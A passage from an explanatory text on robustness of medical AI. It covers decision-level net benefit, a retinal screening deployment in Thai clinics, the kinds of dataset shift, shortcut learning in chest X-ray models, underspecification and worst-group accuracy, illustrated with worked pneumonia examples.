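The manufacturer confirmed the bias beyond a single hospital by repeating the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The health-policy foundation NIHCM reports that adding a prediction of chronic illnesses to the model reduced the bias by 84%.

### Decisions and net benefit

Even with perfect labels, a tool can support bad decisions. Net benefit measures how good the decisions are by putting true and false positives on a single scale. For n patients and a threshold probability t,

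net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t),

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. The last factor is the odds at the threshold, and it follows from what choosing a threshold means. Suppose a doctor gives antibiotics to anyone whose risk of pneumonia is at least 10%. At exactly 10%, the doctor is indifferent between treating and not treating. Of ten such patients, one has pneumonia and nine do not, so the benefit to the one must equal the combined harm to the nine. Each unnecessary treatment then counts one ninth as much as a necessary one. At a threshold of 50%, the two count equally.

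Suppose hospital A's original results came from a threshold of 50%, and the lower threshold, which caught 190 pneumonias and raised 160 false alarms, was 10%.

| Threshold | True positives | False positives | Weight per false positive | Net benefit of tool | Net benefit of treating everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 190 | 160 | 1/9 | 0.172 | 0.111 |
| 50% | 180 | 80 | 1 | 0.100 | −0.600 |

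A net benefit of 0.172 is equivalent to finding 172 pneumonias per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. Treating no one has a net benefit of zero. At both thresholds, the tool has a higher net benefit than treating everyone or treating no one, but at 10% its advantage over treating everyone is only 0.061.

For the ovarian tumor model ADNEX, the earlier counts at a 10% threshold yield a net benefit of 0.443, compared with 0.428 for giving every woman the more extensive operation. The difference is small, even though the model detected 95% of the malignant tumors, because almost half of these women had a malignant tumor and, at so low a threshold, a surgeon loses little by operating extensively on everybody.

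Suppose the pneumonia tool moves to a hospital where only 2% of patients have pneumonia, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Per 1,000 patients, the 50% threshold produces 18 true positives and 98 false positives, for a net benefit of −0.080. Doctors would do better to ignore the tool and treat no one. The 10% threshold produces 19 true positives and 196 false positives, and net benefit is still slightly below zero. The tool is robust in sensitivity and specificity, but the decisions it supports have gone from useful to harmful. Its probabilities were about right for hospital A but are much too high for the new patients.

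A hospital can often fix this without retraining the model. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes a trial at 12 breast screening sites in London. Researchers monitored how many women the system would have recalled for further tests and adjusted its threshold during the study to suit local conditions.

Net benefit uses the labels to count true and false positives. If the label were cost, a model would score well for identifying expensive patients, even if they weren't the ones who most needed care. Net benefit also assumes that every positive result leads to treatment and that the tool always gives an answer.

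### A retinal screening system in Thai clinics

Neither assumption held when Google tested a system for detecting diabetic retinopathy in Thailand. The country has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, half of whom practice in Bangkok, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*. Nurses in local clinics photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that getting a result this way could take up to 10 weeks, while the new system could in principle give one in under 10 minutes.

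Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics over eight months for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. Their fieldwork ran alongside a separate study of the system's accuracy, probably the one by Raumviboonsuk and colleagues. In that study, the system caught 91.4% of vision-threatening cases, more than the regional specialists did, and its specificity of 95.4% was almost identical to theirs.

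In the clinics, however, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject images below a certain quality to protect its accuracy. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and some pictures came out blurred or had dark areas.

Patients whose images the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs, and were frustrated when they had to refer patients whose eyes looked healthy to them. Slow internet connections caused further delays because the system processed images on remote computers. One nurse reported that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

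The rejection rate alone does not show that the system read images poorly. In *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, human readers in an urban screening program judged between 3% and 27% of images ungradable. According to the same paper, about half of patients with such images have significant eye disease, which is a medical reason to refer them. Automatic referral is therefore a reasonable rule where a specialist is nearby, but a burden where the journey takes a day. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the researchers changed the rule during the study. Eye specialists began to review the rejected images together with the patient's medical records, and could then decide whether a visit was necessary.

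When the system worked, nurses could identify a positive case on the spot and refer the patient sooner. Beede described one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, as "unstoppable" with the tool. The fieldwork documented waiting, travel and referrals, but did not measure whether more patients kept their sight, the outcome screening is meant to improve.

### Should robustness be judged by patient outcomes?

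Cases like these support an argument for making patient outcomes the target of every robustness claim in medicine:

1. People use medical AI systems in order to improve patients' health.
2. A robustness claim should concern the objective for which people use the system.
3. When the data change, a system's labels and decisions can hold up while its effect on patients' health gets worse.
4. Therefore, robust labels or decisions are not enough, and the target should be patients' outcomes.

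Most clinical tools are meant to improve patients' health, although some mainly save staff time or money. The claim that a tool can predict its labels correctly without improving outcomes has good support, though less direct than it may seem. Obermeyer and colleagues showed that the program passed over sicker patients, but they did not measure what then happened to those patients. People also cite the COVID-19 pandemic, when developers built hundreds of tools to diagnose the disease or predict its course. MIT Technology Review (2021) concluded that none of them had made a real difference. This is weak evidence for the claim, because reviewers found the tools unfit for clinical use, and the failure of bad tools reveals little about whether good ones would help patients.

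The main objection to judging robustness by outcomes is that they also depend on staff and treatment, which the model does not control. If a hospital runs out of an antibiotic, more of its pneumonia patients will die, even if the tool reads their X-rays as well as ever. The tool would then be judged not robust because of a supply problem. A failing tool could also be judged robust if experienced radiologists caught enough of its errors to keep outcomes good. Outside influences also include the barriers that *AI-Enabled Digital Health Tool Implementation in Clinical Practice Settings* found in staff training, time pressure, infrastructure, workflow and liability rules. *AI in the "Real World"* (2020) attributes the failure in the Thai clinics to a lack of understanding of how the clinics worked before the system arrived.

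This objection rules out simple comparisons of death rates between hospitals with the same tool, but it does not show that outcomes are the wrong target. In Freiesleben and Grote's formula, only the modifier changes, so the relevant question is whether patients would do worse if, for example, the images were darker but staff and treatment stayed the same. Dark images in the Thai clinics would count against the tool because they led to rejected scans and unnecessary journeys, while a shortage of antibiotics would not, because it is not a change in the input data. Randomized trials can help separate a tool's effect on outcomes from the effects of other differences between hospitals.

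The objection still has some force, because the size of the harm depended on the referral rule. Once specialists reviewed the rejected images, dark photographs caused fewer needless journeys, although the model had not changed. Robust outcomes therefore depend on both the model and the care around it, and a claim about them has to specify that care. A developer cannot promise good outcomes in a clinic whose referral rules and staffing are unknown, but it can reasonably promise a minimum net benefit at a stated threshold and for a stated mix of patients, and report how often the tool gives no answer. The clinic is better placed to check whether its patients benefit.

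Developers should not assume that staff will correct a model's mistakes. In the care-management program, doctors made the final enrollment decision for many patients. Of those enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. If the doctors had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score, 26.9% of those enrolled would have been Black.

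### Who sets the objective

In the United States and the European Union, the manufacturer of a medical device states what the device is for. This is called the intended use, or the intended purpose in European law, and regulators assess the evidence with it in mind. For the pneumonia tool, the statement could be: "Analyzes frontal chest X-rays of adults in emergency departments and marks suspected pneumonia, so that a radiologist reads those images sooner."

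In that sentence, the objective is a decision about the order in which a radiologist reads images, and the domain is adults in emergency departments, so a children's hospital lies outside it. A false alarm moves one X-ray up the queue, and a miss delays a reading. If a hospital used the same tool to send patients home without a radiologist's reading, a miss could leave someone with pneumonia untreated. Far fewer misses would be acceptable, and evidence that the tool sorts the queue well would not show that it was safe for the new use.

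A model may be trained for a different objective from the one in its intended-use statement. The care-management score was supposed to identify health needs, but its manufacturer trained it to predict costs. That choice had some justification, since the programs aim partly to save money and the rest of the industry used the same label. But Obermeyer and colleagues note that such programs work mainly by preventing emergencies and that they increase spending on primary care, so total cost was a questionable label even for a buyer who cared only about savings. A hospital could have spotted the mismatch before using the score by asking which label the model was trained on.

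Regulators can also clear a system without requiring it to improve patients' outcomes. According to MIT Technology Review's article on the Thai study, the rules for clearing medical AI in the United States and Europe in 2020 focused mainly on accuracy and did not explicitly require better outcomes. Google's system already had European clearance, which also covered Thailand. The Thai health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, and patients wanted a result the same day. The developers set a strict limit on image quality, which protected accuracy but made both goals harder to achieve.

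## How clinical data vary, and why models then fail

A pneumonia tool may work as well in a second hospital as in the first, then fail in a third that looks much the same. Whether it fails depends on which part of the data has changed. Probability notation describes the possible changes precisely and helps explain why a model can fail even though the disease is the same everywhere.

### Four kinds of shift

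Let X be everything the tool receives about a patient, here an X-ray, and let Y be 1 if the patient has pneumonia and 0 if not. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the frequency of every combination of X-ray and diagnosis. There are two ways to split it into factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y ∣ X) = P(Y) · P(X ∣ Y).

*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) lists the four shifts that arise when one factor in a pair changes and the other stays the same. When diagnosing pneumonia from X-rays, the first pair is P(X), how common each kind of X-ray is, and P(Y ∣ X), the risk of pneumonia for a patient with a given kind of X-ray. The second pair is P(Y), the share of patients with pneumonia, and P(X ∣ Y), how X-rays look among patients with and without it.

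| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Clinical cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y ∣ X) | The new patients are older |
| Concept shift | P(Y ∣ X) | P(X) | A new treatment lowers the risk for patients with the same readings |
| Prevalence shift (label shift) | P(Y) | P(X ∣ Y) | A disease is more common in winter |
| Anti-causal features shift | P(X ∣ Y) | P(Y) | A different scanner shows the same disease differently |

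A covariate shift can lower a model's sensitivity even though the relation between inputs and disease has not changed. Suppose a model gives every patient the correct risk of pneumonia, which is 90% for a dense shadow on the lung and 30% for a faint one, and the hospital flags patients with a risk of 50% or more. Among 100 patients with dense shadows and 100 with faint ones, 120 have pneumonia and the hospital flags 90 of them, a sensitivity of 75%. Another hospital using the same threshold has 20 patients with dense shadows and 180 with faint ones. It flags 18 of the 72 who have pneumonia, a sensitivity of 25%. The predicted risks are still correct, but sensitivity is lower because more of the patients with pneumonia have faint shadows.

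Real models also do worse on kinds of patients who were rare in their training data. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* reports on a system installed at Phu Tho General Hospital in Vietnam. Many of the abnormal X-rays it missed showed broken ribs or collarbones, and only 0.46% of its training images had that label.

In a concept shift, the same readings come to indicate something different. In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off the Epic Sepsis Model because it was producing spurious alerts. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, explain that the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Concept shift can also be gradual. According to their *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*,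 one set of cardiovascular disease predictions became badly calibrated over the years, most likely because more people were taking statins.

The relation can also change because Y is redefined. When doctors replaced the Sepsis-2 criteria with Sepsis-3, they began to define sepsis by signs of failing organs instead of signs of inflammation. A patient could then gain or lose the label "sepsis" without any change in health.

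These kinds of shift usually occur together. Finlayson and colleagues also mention changes in the demographics of Michigan's patients, so the hospital probably had a covariate shift and a concept shift at the same time. Butler and colleagues write that such joint shifts are more common than not in healthcare, and that a remedy designed for one kind of shift may not work on a mixture.

### Moving the pneumonia tool to a clinic

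Suppose an outpatient clinic starts using hospital A's tool. As in the earlier net-benefit example, only 20 of every 1,000 patients there have pneumonia. X-rays of patients with pneumonia look the same as they do at hospital A, and so do X-rays of healthy lungs, so this is a pure prevalence shift.

| Per 1,000 patients | Hospital A | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 200 | 20 |
| True positives | 180 | 18 |
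| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Positive results that are correct | 69% | 15.5% |
| Negative results that are correct | 97.3% | 99.8% |

Sensitivity and specificity stay the same because each is calculated within one group, the sick or the healthy. The AUROC compares sick patients with healthy ones, so it does not change either. The positive predictive value mixes the two groups. Writing p for the prevalence,

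positive predictive value = sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

With p at 2%, that is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), or 15.5%.

The tool is therefore robust to the move if the target is sensitivity or specificity, but far from robust if it is positive predictive value. A developer could truthfully report that performance had not changed, while the clinic's doctors found that more than five in six positive results were wrong. If a positive result leads straight to treatment, sensitivity and specificity are not enough as targets.

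Positive predictive value depends on how common pneumonia is among the clinic's patients as well as on the tool, so no tool with the same sensitivity and specificity could do better there. It makes sense to state a minimum sensitivity and specificity, along with the prevalences the claim covers. If both are 90%, at least half of the positive results are correct only where 10% or more of the patients have pneumonia. A developer who promises that at least half will be correct should therefore exclude the clinic, where prevalence is lower, from the tool's stated domain.

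Prevalence has just as large an effect on positive predictive value in real data. Zech and colleagues trained one of their pneumonia models at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label. They tested it there and at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, where 1.2% did, setting the threshold separately at each site to catch 95% of cases. The positive predictive value was 48.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.4% at the NIH. Specificity also fell, from 43% to 18%, but this explains little of the difference, because the positive predictive value at the NIH would still have been only about 2% if specificity had stayed at 43%.

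The system's F1 score fell from 0.831 in development to 0.653 at Phu Tho General Hospital. The F1 score averages sensitivity and positive predictive value, giving more weight to the lower of the two. The share of abnormal X-rays was also lower at the hospital, at 27.9% instead of 48.4%. If the system's sensitivity and specificity had been equal and had not changed, this difference alone would have lowered the score to about 0.74, roughly half of the drop. Other differences, such as the scanners or the extra clinical information that radiologists there had, might explain the rest.

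A prevalence shift also changes P(Y ∣ X), since a patient with a given X-ray is less likely to have pneumonia at the clinic than at hospital A. It differs from a concept shift in that the change follows a known rule, Bayes' theorem:

odds of pneumonia given X = odds before the X-ray × P(X ∣ Y = 1) / P(X ∣ Y = 0).

The last fraction is the same in both places. The odds before the X-ray are 1 to 4 at hospital A and 1 to 49 at the clinic. The clinic should therefore multiply the odds for every prediction by 4/49, which doesn't require retraining the network. A predicted risk of 50% becomes 7.5%, and one of 10% becomes 0.9%.

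This correction works only if pneumonia looks the same in both places. Butler and colleagues point out that primary care patients tend to be at an earlier stage of disease than hospital patients. If the clinic's pneumonias are milder and fainter, sensitivity will also fall, and adjusting for prevalence will not restore it.

### Equipment, missing tests and the passage of time

Finlayson and colleagues sort the causes of dataset shift into changes in technology, changes in population and setting, and changes in behavior, including those the model itself causes. In many of their examples, no one's health has changed.

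One model predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests and vital signs. Its performance dropped suddenly when the hospital switched its data-management software from CareVue to MetaVision, which recorded the same measurements slightly differently. Researchers then changed how the model received its inputs, and it worked with both products. A new laboratory test can cause a subtler problem. Older tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, were positive almost only in patients having a heart attack, but newer, more sensitive tests are positive in many other situations. A model trained on the older results would make errors when interpreting the new ones.

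Skin photographs vary with the habits of the person who takes them. Researchers tested a commercial melanoma detector on photographs of the same moles before and after someone marked the skin with a surgical pen, and its specificity differed by up to 40%, depending on the marker. Dermatologists, family doctors and patients may mark moles at different rates, so the detector could perform quite differently for each group.

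Missing data are harder to think about because a gap in the record can carry information. Doctors often order a blood test because they are worried about a patient, so patients with a result are more likely to have seemed ill. One study cited by Finlayson and colleagues found that for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order was more important in a predictive model than the result. If a hospital adds the test to a standard set for all patients, healthy patients' records will also contain a result, which may raise their risk scores.

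Clinical data can change abruptly when coding or payment rules change. When American health insurers moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, one in six diagnostic categories immediately rose or fell by more than 20% in claims data from over 18 million adults. New sepsis codes and payment rules from the US Medicare agency increased recorded cases of severe sepsis 2.8-fold. The reported death rate among these patients fell, which suggests that hospitals had started to apply the label to milder cases.

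### What unlabeled data cannot reveal

A hospital sees the inputs immediately but may not learn the diagnoses for weeks. Until then, it can detect a change in P(X), the distribution of the inputs, but not in P(Y ∣ X), the probability of a diagnosis given those inputs, because unlabelled data do not record which patients were ill.

Suppose hospital A's tool has always flagged 260 patients per 1,000 and now flags 116. One explanation is that pneumonia has become rarer. If 20 patients in 1,000 have it, the tool should flag 116 patients, with 18 true positives and 98 false alarms.

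Another explanation is a new infection that usually leaves no trace on an X-ray. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients still have pneumonia, but the X-rays of 180 of them look the same as those of healthy people. The tool flags 18 of the 20 whose pneumonia looks as it used to. Because it also flags a tenth of healthy-looking X-rays, it flags 18 of the other 180 patients with pneumonia and 80 of the 800 without it. The total flagged is again 116.

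The two explanations predict exactly the same mix of X-rays, but the tool misses 2 patients with pneumonia under one and 164 under the other. No analysis of the images could show which explanation is true, so the hospital needs some diagnoses to find out. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, describe software with the same limit. It can compare inputs between months or hospitals without labels, but to study concept shift it splits the data by recorded outcome. They call it a "silent failure" when a system keeps making predictions without a warning although its assumptions no longer hold.

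Unlabeled data become more useful if someone knows what kind of shift has occurred, which has to be learned from another source. If the hospital knew that only the prevalence had changed, it could calculate a prevalence of 2% from the 116 flags.

### What causal diagrams add

Butler and colleagues propose recording this knowledge in a diagram. An arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would affect the second. A separate symbol stands for the hospital or period, and its arrows point to the variables that differ between hospitals or periods for reasons the other arrows do not capture.

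A hypothetical sepsis model that fails at a second hospital illustrates the need to diagram what differs between hospitals. The inputs at the second hospital have a different distribution, so the investigators try importance weighting, a standard correction for covariate shift that gives more weight to training patients who resemble the new hospital's. It barely helps, because the hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient. The solution is to recalibrate the measurements. A diagram would have shown this with an arrow from the hospital to the readings rather than to the patients.

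The direction of causation suggests which factor of the joint distribution will stay the same. Smoking causes lung cancer, so a hospital with more smokers will have more cancer, but this alone does not change the risk for a given smoker. Pneumonia causes shadows on an X-ray, so a hospital with more pneumonia will see more shadows, but each case will look the same on the X-ray. Covariate shift is therefore a reasonable assumption when a model predicts a disease from its causes, and prevalence shift is a reasonable assumption when it diagnoses a disease from its effects.

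For the melanoma detector, the diagram has two routes into the photograph:

disease → appearance of the mole → photograph

clinic's habits → pen marks → photograph

Whether someone marks a mole depends on its appearance and on the clinic's habits, so marks and melanoma are correlated in the training data. Those habits vary from place to place. A developer who has diagrammed these causes can edit the marks out of the training images, or collect images from clinics with different habits, before the detector fails.

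The method depends on the accuracy of the diagram. Butler and colleagues accept that diagrams of real systems are often wrong or incomplete, and that some influences, such as professional norms, may be hard to describe formally. Even a flawed diagram is useful, because it shows assumptions clearly enough for a clinician to object to them.

### How a model learns a shortcut

The pen marks are a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the development data but has no stable link to the disease. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DISCERN*, give an example small enough to calculate, and dementia is a convenient illustration. In the whole population, half the people have the disease, half are old, and the two are unrelated. A study recruits unevenly, so that 90% of its participants are either old and ill or young and healthy. Let S be +1 for ill and −1 for healthy, and let B be +1 for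 old and −1 for young. A measurement D, such as the loss of brain tissue, increases with both:

D = S + B + noise,

where the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5.

A rule that calls every old participant ill and every young one healthy is wrong for 10% of the participants. A better rule subtracts age from the measurement, which leaves S plus noise. The sign of that sum is wrong only when the noise exceeds two standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens 2.3% of the time.

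The rule with the fewest errors in this study relies mainly on the corrected measurement, but in doubtful cases it leans toward "ill" for old participants and "healthy" for young ones. A second study might recruit the other way round, so that 90% of its participants are either old and healthy or young and ill.

| Rule | Errors in the original study | Errors in the reversed study |
|---|---|---|
| Age alone | 10% | 90% |
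| Measurement corrected for age | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Best combination for the original study | 1.2% | 6.7% |

Training only lowers the loss, and the loss has no term for whether a pattern comes from the disease or from the way a study recruited people. Training therefore pushes the model toward the combined rule, even though the corrected measurement was available and nearly sufficient.

An ordinary test set cannot expose the problem, because developers draw it from the same study. The same link between age and disease holds there, so the combined rule scores best. That result is correct for future patients who arrive in the same way, but only data in which the link is weaker, absent or reversed can reveal how much the model depended on it. The problem is worse with medical images, because a scanner's characteristic pattern is often much easier to detect than an early infection.

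### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues looked for this problem in real X-rays. They trained one model on data from the NIH, one on data from Mount Sinai and one on both. They then tested all three on held-out patients from each system and on patients from a third, the Indiana University Network for Patient Care, which had supplied no training data. The table gives the AUROC.

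| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | Both, pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each of the two models trained at a single site did worse at the other model's site. Their smaller drops at Indiana could be due to chance, because Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia.

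The model trained on both hospital systems had an AUROC of 0.733 on NIH patients and 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients, but 0.931 on the two groups combined. AUROC measures how often a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. Because pneumonia was almost 30 times as common at Mount Sinai, in nearly three quarters of the pooled pairs the patient with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the one without it came from the NIH. A model can rank those pairs correctly by recognizing the hospital. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the X-ray, gave an AUROC of 0.861.

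The researchers then trained a network to identify the hospital from the image. It correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but the network didn't need it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

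These findings show that the pneumonia models could have used the hospital as a shortcut, but they don't prove that the models did. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues varied how much this shortcut would help a model predict pneumonia. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. The overall pneumonia rate was 5% in every group, but the division of cases between the two systems varied.

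| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and at the NIH | AUROC on pooled test | AUROC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When a patient's hospital did not help predict pneumonia, the model performed equally well at the training hospitals and in Indiana. The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the model performed at the training hospitals and the further its performance in Indiana fell behind. A developer who chose among the five models by their scores at the training hospitals would have picked the one that scored lowest in Indiana, although the small number of cases there makes that ranking uncertain.

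In the main comparison, the model trained on both hospital systems had the highest score in Indiana as well, so the results don't show that pooling data from hospitals is a mistake. But its AUROC was 0.931 on data from the two systems it was trained on and 0.815 in Indiana, so the first score was a misleading guide to how well it would perform there. The hospitals also differed in more than their machines. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were portable scans of inpatients, while all of Indiana's were of outpatients. The software that labeled Mount Sinai's reports also counted pneumonia as present even where a radiologist had only raised the possibility.

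Training a model for a single hospital does not remove the risk. At Mount Sinai, a network perfectly separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department. The researchers later found that the departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white inverted. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, so knowing which machine took an image helped predict the diagnosis. Finlayson and colleagues describe a hip fracture model that similarly relied on the scanner and the date of the order. Its performance dropped significantly when researchers compared patients matched on these factors.

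### COVID-19 and the markings on X-rays

During the pandemic, developers needed X-rays of a new disease quickly, and many took the images with COVID-19 from one collection and the images without it from another. Any difference between the collections then predicted the label, so a model could use that difference as a shortcut instead of detecting the disease.

Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee at the University of Washington audited the resulting models in 2021. Published studies usually provided instructions for building a model rather than the model itself, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The researchers therefore built a model typical of dozens of studies, made hundreds of slightly different variants, and tested them on thousands of X-rays. Performance fell when the images came from new datasets. According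 to the university's Allen School (2021), the models relied on shortcuts rather than learning medical pathology.

DeGrave and colleagues used three methods to find the shortcuts. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs and sometimes text, arrows or the corners of the image. Some saliency maps hardly change when the model does, so this evidence is suggestive at best. The researchers also trained networks to alter X-rays so that negative images looked positive and positive ones looked negative. The altered images usually fooled the original models, so those models must have been using something that the alterations had changed. In the most direct test, the researchers swapped the written markings between a positive and a negative X-ray, leaving the lungs unchanged, and found that the models' performance still depended on the text. Unlike a comparison between hospitals, this swap isolates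 one feature. It is an intervention of the kind that Freiesleben and Grote's "do" describes.

*Evaluation of deep learning for COVID‐19 diagnosis* used one collection of COVID-19 X-rays throughout but took the normal X-rays from either of two others. A network called VGG19, trained with normal images from one collection and tested with normal images from the other, had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 0%, so it classified every normal X-ray as COVID-19. It had most likely learned to recognize the collection of normal images used in training and classified everything else as COVID-19. With both collections of normal images, overall accuracy was 48%, about the same as chance.

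DeGrave and Janizek found that better data made a much larger difference than the choice of network, which mattered little. They recommend that each institution contribute X-rays from patients with and without the disease, so that recognizing the institution no longer helps a model predict the disease.

### Underspecification

The recruitment example had a single best rule for the training data, but real networks have millions of adjustable numbers, and many different settings of them fit the data about equally well. Freiesleben and Grote briefly mention this as the "Rashomon effect". It matters for robustness because models that do equally well on the test set can behave differently after a shift, and the usual procedure doesn't determine which one the developer gets. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google drew attention to this problem, which they call underspecification.

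Suppose two versions of hospital A's tool both have a sensitivity and specificity of 90% when tested there. One responds to shadows on the lungs. The other responds to the word "portable" printed on the image, which at hospital A appears on 90% of X-rays with pneumonia and 10% of those without. Hospital B X-rays half of its patients on a portable machine, whether or not they have pneumonia. If shadows look the same at hospital B, the first version will still have a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, but the second will flag half of the patients with pneumonia and half of those without, which is no better than chance.

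Underspecification differs from the problem in Zhu and colleagues' example, where training favored the shortcut because it raised the home score. With underspecification, different models can get the same home score, and which one training produces may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers it started with. DeGrave gave this as a reason for auditing hundreds of models, since the same published directions could produce "a whole range of models". An audit of one model may therefore not hold for a retrained version, which may have different weaknesses even if the developer uses the same method and gets the same test score.

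A larger test set from hospital A would only show more precisely that the two versions perform equally well there. To choose between them, the developer needs either data in which the markings and the disease do not always occur together, or a reason from outside the data to prefer one version, such as the knowledge that printed text cannot cause pneumonia.

### Is a shortcut a fault if it holds everywhere?

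Some shortcuts come from medical practice that is the same in every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, air in the chest that makes a lung collapse. Doctors treat it by inserting a tube, so many X-rays that show a pneumothorax also show a tube, which is easier to see. A model that detects the tube instead of the pneumothorax might therefore pass a test in any hospital.

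One could defend such a model by arguing that it only needs to predict well. Freiesleben and Grote describe machine learning as an approach in which predictive performance matters more than representing the world faithfully, and by their definition a target that stays stable across the whole domain is robust, however the model achieves this. Doctors also use indirect evidence, and a patient's need for a portable X-ray is a legitimate reason to think pneumonia more likely. Butler and colleagues note that unstable features may still be useful for prediction, although nobody can verify their value in advance.

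A model that detects pneumothorax by recognising the chest tubes used to treat it helps nobody, even if it performs consistently. Suppose that in every hospital 80 of 100 patients with a pneumothorax already have a tube, and the model finds those 80 and misses the rest. Its sensitivity is 80% in every hospital, but zero among undiagnosed patients, the group for whom a hospital would buy it. The model is robust, but to the wrong target. Measuring sensitivity among untreated patients instead would have revealed the failure immediately.

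The portable machine is harder to judge, because whether using it as a clue is a fault depends on who receives the tool's output and what else they know. If the tool works alone, for example to decide which X-ray a radiologist reads first, the clue may improve the order. If a doctor combines the tool's output with what is already known about the patient, the same fact counts twice, once in the doctor's judgment and once in the tool's probability.

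Even a harmless shortcut makes a claim of robustness harder to support, because the claim covers future use as well as current use. A hospital can replace its scanners in a weekend, much faster than disease mechanisms change. At Mount Sinai, the researchers noticed the inverted images only when they checked the X-rays by hand, after the network had learned to separate the departments perfectly. A hospital that doesn't know its model depends on a particular machine has no reason to retest the model when it replaces that machine.

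## How reliable: averages, worst groups and worst cases

"Reliably" can mean that a tool succeeds on average, in every group of patients, in the worst case, or every time someone repeats the same request. The same tool can meet one of these standards and fall far short of another, so anyone who claims that a tool is robust has to specify which standard they are using.

### One tool under four standards

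Suppose nine in ten of a hospital's patients can stand for a chest X-ray, and the rest have theirs in bed. A tool reads the X-rays correctly for 95% of the patients who can stand, but for only 60% of those in bed.

| Meaning of "reliably" | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On average | Share of all patients whom the tool classifies correctly | 91.5% |
| In every group | Accuracy in the group where it is lowest | 60% |
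| In the worst case | Lowest accuracy in any subpopulation of at least a stated size | 15%, if the size is 10% of patients and anyone may belong to it |
| On every repetition | Share of patients for whom several runs on the same X-ray are all correct | 91.5%, if the tool always gives the same answer for the same image |

The average accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. If the tool moves to a hospital where half of the patients have their X-ray in bed, the average falls to 77.5%, although the tool works as well as before for each group. Worst-group accuracy stays at 60%, and no mix of these two groups can bring the average below that, so it is a useful figure for a buyer whose patients differ from the developer's. The average can fall below 60% if accuracy within a group also drops, for example because the new hospital's portable machine takes poorer pictures.

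Worst-group accuracy also depends on how the groups are defined. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The model's error differs markedly between groups defined by age and race together, which a breakdown by age or race alone can hide.

Dividing patients into more and smaller groups makes it more likely that a tool will look inaccurate in one of them by chance. Suppose a tool is 90% accurate in each of 20 groups, and a hospital tests it on 50 patients from each. By chance alone, the lowest of the 20 measured accuracies will typically be about 82%. A hospital that reports only its worst group will therefore tend to make the tool look worse than it is, and should test that group again on new patients before acting on the result.

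### The worst subpopulation

Li and colleagues propose a measure that does not require anyone to list the groups in advance:

W(α) = max over Q of E[loss for patients in Q],

where Q is any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of patients. (Here α is a share of patients, not the tolerance in Freiesleben and Grote's formula.) If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a right answer as 0, W(α) is the highest error rate in any subpopulation of that size. To calculate it, one ranks patients from the highest expected loss to the lowest and averages over the top share α.

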